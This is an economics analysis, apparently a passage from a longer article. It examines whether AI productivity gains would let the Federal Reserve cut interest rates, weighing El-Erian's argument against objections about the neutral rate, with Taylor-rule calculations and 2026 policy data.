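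Reports of the speech give no growth or unemployment rates for these scenarios. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for its own scenarios, which are not the Fed's, although Jones is one of the task force's leaders. In the paper's modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In its extreme case, GDP grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. A central bank could treat the modest case as ordinary business, but it has almost no experience that would prepare it for the extreme one.

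Warsh's three scenarios leave out one that matters to El-Erian, in which AI pushes prices up before it raises productivity. This omission is strange because the Fed has a 2% inflation target. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, noted that Warsh did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data centre construction for faster price rises. According to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026), several officials had already said they saw clearer evidence of AI raising demand than of widespread productivity gains.

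The Fed had also begun considering scenarios for AI before Warsh became chair. Michael Barr, one of its governors, gave a speech on hypothetical futures for AI in February 2025, while Powell was chair. A year later, Fortune (2026) reported that Barr had set out three scenarios, including one in which a large share of the population becomes "essentially unemployable", but thought the data fitted gradual adoption better. The change under Warsh is that the Board's staff are modelling the possibilities and the chairman is presenting them.

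### Can the Fed see a productivity boom coming?

The best argument for caution is that productivity growth is very noisy. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, pointed out in May 2026 that the year-over-year rate swings between minus 2% and 7%, around a long-run average of just over 2%. Statisticians also revise the figures, often by meaningful amounts.

As a rough calculation, suppose AI raises average productivity growth by one percentage point, and growth in any single year typically differs from the average by 1.5 points, independently of other years. After two years, chance alone could easily move the measured average by about one point (1.5 ÷ √2 ≈ 1.1), as much as AI would. It would take about nine years for AI's effect to be twice as large as the typical chance variation (1.5 ÷ √9 = 0.5).

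The Fed doesn't need that much certainty to act and can look at other evidence, but so far that evidence is not very encouraging. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Fed staff members Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who did most of their analysis in June, found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appeared small. They think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the bank's president, a self-described optimist about AI, calls the data "inconclusive" on whether productivity has entered a lasting period of faster growth. Warsh agreed in November that recent quarters had been fairly strong but did not yet show a clear break in the trend.

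These are reasons not to assume a boom, but they also support El-Erian's complaint. If confirming a change might take nine years of figures, a strictly data-dependent Fed would miss most of it.

Even if the Fed knew exactly what AI would be able to do in 2030, it would still not know how fast productivity would grow. In August 2026, on their blog Money and Banking, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz discussed a survey that asked economists to consider three levels of AI capability by 2030. At the lowest level, AI is an assistant. At the middle level, it is a collaborator that can drive a car as well as a person can. At the highest, it compresses years of research into days and can work in any home or factory. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz report that forecasters disagree far more about AI's economic effects than about its capabilities.

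They conclude that scenarios are "the only practical tool" for such a wide range of outcomes, which supports El-Erian's request. The Fed should therefore probably state its view of productivity as a range and indicate which evidence would move that view towards either end.

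## Would productivity gains from AI let the Fed set lower interest rates?

El-Erian thinks the Fed could keep interest rates lower if it became convinced that AI had raised productivity growth. In November 2025, according to Lichtenberg's paraphrase, he said that if the United States gets the diffusion of AI right, the increase in productivity could allow looser monetary policy than would otherwise be possible.

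This claim is modest because it compares interest rates with what they would have been without the gains, so he could be right even if rates rose from today's level. A month later, in *Mohamed El-Erian argues that the US economy is locked in a tense…*, he went further, writing that fast enough gains could bring a "non-inflationary boom", "enabling the Fed to cut rates more aggressively". But this was the good case among his three scenarios for 2026, not the central one.

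The argument was common by February 2026, when Ramesh Ponnuru called it backward in National Review's *An Interest-Rate Fallacy* (2026) and named El-Erian as one of the people making it. In Ponnuru's summary, El-Erian says that "higher productivity paves the way for higher non-inflationary growth". Later that month, El-Erian wrote in *What Will the Fed's "Warsh Era" Bring?* (2026) that an AI-driven surge in productivity could raise the economy's non-inflationary "speed limit".

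### How productivity could hold rates down

If wages rise by 4% a year and productivity by 1.5%, the labour cost of each unit of output rises by about 2.5%. If productivity grows by 2.5% instead, that cost rises by only about 1.5%, and firms can raise prices more slowly without losing profit. Potential output also grows faster, so the economy can meet more demand before inflation picks up. With lower inflation, the Fed can set a lower interest rate.

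The relief on labour costs may not last. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, explains why in *The real Greenspan lesson for Warsh on inflation* (2026). Wages adjust less often than prices, so an unexpected rise in productivity can slow price growth at first, but the effect fades once wages catch up. Over the long run, Furman writes, inflation depends on monetary policy, not productivity.

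### Why the neutral rate might rise

Ponnuru and Furman's main objection is that faster productivity growth, if people expect it to last, raises the neutral rate (r*), the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Households save less because they expect higher incomes, and firms invest more because they expect higher returns, so more borrowers compete for fewer savings. Leaving the Fed's own rate unchanged would then stimulate the economy.

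Ponnuru accepts part of El-Erian's argument. Growth in total spending roughly equals output growth plus inflation. If spending grows by 5% a year and output growth rises from 2% to 3%, inflation must fall from 3% to 2%. But inflation falls that much only if spending keeps growing at 5%, and people who expect to be richer will spend more unless higher interest rates discourage them.

Several Fed officials agree with the objection. The Canadian financial group Desjardins quotes the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, as saying that lasting increases in productivity growth would probably raise the neutral rate, at least for a time.

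AI could instead lower interest rates by increasing inequality, according to a note in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026), a speech by St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem. If AI displaces labour, workers' share of income could fall and inequality could rise. Richer households tend to save more of what they earn, so more savings would be available to lend. This would prove El-Erian right about lower rates, but through an outcome he wants governments to prevent.

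Both effects may be small in the near term. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook* cites a Financial Times report on a poll of 45 economists, taken soon after President Trump nominated Warsh. Almost 60% thought that over two years AI would lower inflation and the neutral rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

### An illustration with the Taylor rule

The Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor published in 1993, is a simple formula for setting a central bank's interest rate. The Fed doesn't follow it mechanically, but it shows how the two sides of the argument fit together:

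Rate = neutral rate + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds potential output. The numbers below are invented, and all are percentages.

| | Neutral rate | Inflation | Output gap | Fed's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 3 | 1 | **5** |
| AI lowers inflation and closes the gap | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | **3.75** |
| The same, but the neutral rate also rises | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | **4.75** |
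| The neutral rate rises before any gains arrive | 2 | 3 | 1 | **6** |

Under El-Erian's argument, the Fed's rate falls from 5% to 3.75%. If the neutral rate also rises by one point, most of that cut disappears, and if it rises by more than 1.25 points, the Fed's rate ends up above 5%. The 6% in the last row is probably too low, because people spending money they expect to earn later would push up inflation and the output gap as well.

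The table also suggests a better version of El-Erian's claim. Companies and investors are already betting heavily on AI, so the economy may be closer to the last row than to the first. In that case, achieving the productivity gains would let the Fed lower its rate from 6% to 4.75%. El-Erian said "if the US gets diffusion right", and diffusion would turn those bets into output. On this reading he is probably correct, but good diffusion would mostly reverse a rate increase that the AI boom had caused.

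### Does it matter if people see the gains coming?

In the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), the bank's economists Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan model an economy in which households and firms learn that productivity will be substantially higher in a year. Households expect higher incomes and start spending more at once, and firms invest a little more. The economy can't yet produce more, so inflation rises and the Fed raises rates.

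If the gains arrive on time, potential output rises, inflation falls back towards 2% and the Fed can cut. If they don't, growth drops sharply while inflation stays high, so the Fed has to keep rates above their normal level despite the weak economy.

The economists also modeled what happens if the Fed holds its rate constant throughout. Inflation rises much more at first and stays above target even after the productivity gains arrive. By then the neutral rate has gone up, so the unchanged rate stimulates the economy more than before.

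In the model, the Fed's decisions do not affect productivity, a limitation that matters for El-Erian's argument. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan acknowledge that if the technology already exists and firms only have to adopt it, high interest rates could slow adoption and low ones could speed it up. Musalem thinks that cutting rates for this reason would take "a lot of faith", both that AI will deliver the expected gains and that the Fed's rate has much influence on investment in it.

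Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, argued in May 2026 that the right response to a productivity boom depends on whether people expect it. In *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (Barlevy, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), four economists at his bank simulated ten years in which productivity grows one percentage point faster than usual. They found that the Fed should cut its rate by about 0.75 points if the faster growth keeps taking people by surprise, but raise it by about 0.5 points if everyone expects the growth from the start.

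Inflation falls by about the same amount in both cases, so El-Erian could be right about a non-inflationary boom but wrong about the rate cuts. When people expect the boom, inflation stays low because the Fed has raised rates. If the Fed ignores the change in the neutral rate and waits for inflation to appear, the economy overheats and rates end up higher than if the Fed had acted early.

Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, doubted that people would bring forward so much spending. Many are slow to change their habits, and many cannot borrow against future income. Barlevy and colleagues added both features to the model, with about a third of households spending everything they earn, and the direction of the results stayed the same. This does not establish how large the effect would be in practice.

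In reality, people will expect some of the gains and not others. If the two effects can simply be added together, a rough calculation suggests the Fed should leave its rate unchanged when people expect 60% of the extra growth (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4 × 0.75) and raise it when they expect more.

There is no direct measure of that share, but it is probably high. Barlevy and colleagues cite a survey in which the median respondents among economists, people in technology and the public all expected productivity growth to rise significantly within ten years. According to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates*, business leaders take an AI boom for granted more than they did the boom of the 1990s. Goolsbee worries about people "counting the chickens", for example by spending gains on technology shares before the productivity behind them exists.

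According to Reuters' *Fed's Williams* (2026), John Williams of the New York Fed said that expectations adjust only gradually after productivity growth changes, so at first the economy behaves as if the increase were temporary. Musalem explains that with a temporary increase, lower costs tend to outweigh higher demand, which can allow lower rates. El-Erian might therefore be right for a period, until people realise that the gains will last. With AI, however, expectations seem to have risen ahead of productivity.

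### What did Greenspan do?

People who expect AI to bring lower rates often cite Alan Greenspan. In the mid-1990s, profits were strong and wages were rising, yet inflation was falling. Greenspan concluded that productivity must be growing faster than the official figures showed and argued against raising rates.

The Fed didn't ease policy either, according to Musalem. It kept its rate above 5% while underlying inflation fell from around 3% towards 2%, so the inflation-adjusted rate stayed above 3%. It did cut rates in 1998, but because of a financial crisis that had spread from Asia and brought down a large American hedge fund. It then raised rates six times in less than a year in 1999 and 2000.

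Contrary to the usual lesson drawn from the 1990s boom, Furman concludes that the Fed may need to raise rates again if an AI boom arrives. In a May 1999 speech, Greenspan credited productivity with slowing inflation. The Fed raised rates a month later, and inflation still rose by about half a percentage point over the following year. Furman accepts, though, that Greenspan's theory may well have been right about the first few years of the boom.

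The Greenspan precedent fits what El-Erian said in November 2025 better than what he wrote in December. Greenspan probably kept rates lower than a more sceptical chairman would have, but he did not cut them in response to productivity growth. He also had help that Warsh lacks. Musalem lists improving government finances, expanding global trade and cheap commodities, and says such forces are now absent or working in the opposite direction.

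### Productivity, inflation and rates in late 2026

US productivity has grown about 2.5% a year since 2023, compared with 1.1% from 2011 to 2019, according to Barlevy and colleagues. It is less clear whether the faster growth will last or whether AI caused it. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the pattern across industries looks more like firms shedding surplus workers they had kept on during the pandemic. Musalem's staff estimated a 25% probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026. The strong third quarter may have raised that probability, but one quarter of data is weak evidence.

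Inflation has worsened, with consumer prices rising by 3.7% in the year to September (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented together*). The Fed raised rates that month for the first time in three years, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high* (2026). In October it held its rate at 3.75% to 4%, though two of the twelve voters wanted another rise.

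The Fed had to raise rates even though productivity growth was strong. El-Erian's more modest claim could still be right, because rates might have been even higher without that growth. AI's effect is also hard to isolate in 2026 because, as Axios reported, the Iran war and tariffs were pushing up prices too.

The Fed's rate was also low for an economy with this much inflation. After subtracting inflation of 3.7%, the rate was roughly zero, compared with more than 3% in the mid-1990s under Greenspan. With a neutral rate of 1% and no output gap, the Taylor rule would give a rate of 5.55%. Using the inflation measure that the Fed targets, which usually runs a little lower than consumer price inflation, would bring that figure down, but probably not to 4%.

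Warsh's defence of the October decision sounded much like El-Erian's argument. He said most of his colleagues did not think the economy was overheating. According to *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation* (Rainey, 2026), he was relaxed about strong growth partly because he thinks rising productivity lets the economy grow faster without inflation. If that belief helped to prevent a rate rise in October, policy was already looser than it would otherwise have been, because of gains that may not last. Musalem would rather keep rates high enough to restrain demand now and cut later if the gains prove real. That seems safer, because in his own bank's model the Fed does worse if it holds rates steady in the hope that the gains are real.

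### Do El-Erian's other statements fit?

El-Erian has not campaigned for rate cuts. In January 2026, he wrote that governments needed lasting productivity improvements rather than stimulus through spending and lower interest rates. This is consistent with his claim that productivity comes first and lower rates follow. In the February column, he wrote that people who focused on how hard Warsh would push for cuts were missing the larger problems at the Fed.

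In June, El-Erian forecast in *Mohamed El-Erian's Fed warning* that the Fed would leave rates unchanged in 2026, so he evidently did not expect productivity gains to bring cuts that soon. The Fed raised rates within three months of his forecast.

El-Erian's September column is harder to reconcile with the claim, because in it he partly blamed AI borrowing for higher interest rates. His argument that firms borrow more because they expect high returns from AI, which raises interest rates, is half of Furman's objection.

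El-Erian said in October that tighter money would hurt housing and consumer credit more than large technology companies, according to EconoTimes' *El-Erian Says AI Companies Face a Sharper Test as Market Matures* (2026). The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that data-centre investment is pushing rates up, but that lower housing investment is offsetting the effect for now.

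El-Erian can reconcile these claims by saying that AI raises rates while companies are building it and lowers them once it spreads. Some of the upward pressure on rates should ease when the building slows. But if AI raises productivity growth for many years, as he hopes, households will keep expecting higher incomes and firms will keep finding profitable investments. The neutral rate would then stay high well after the data centres were finished, and he has not explained why the Fed's rate would fall anyway.
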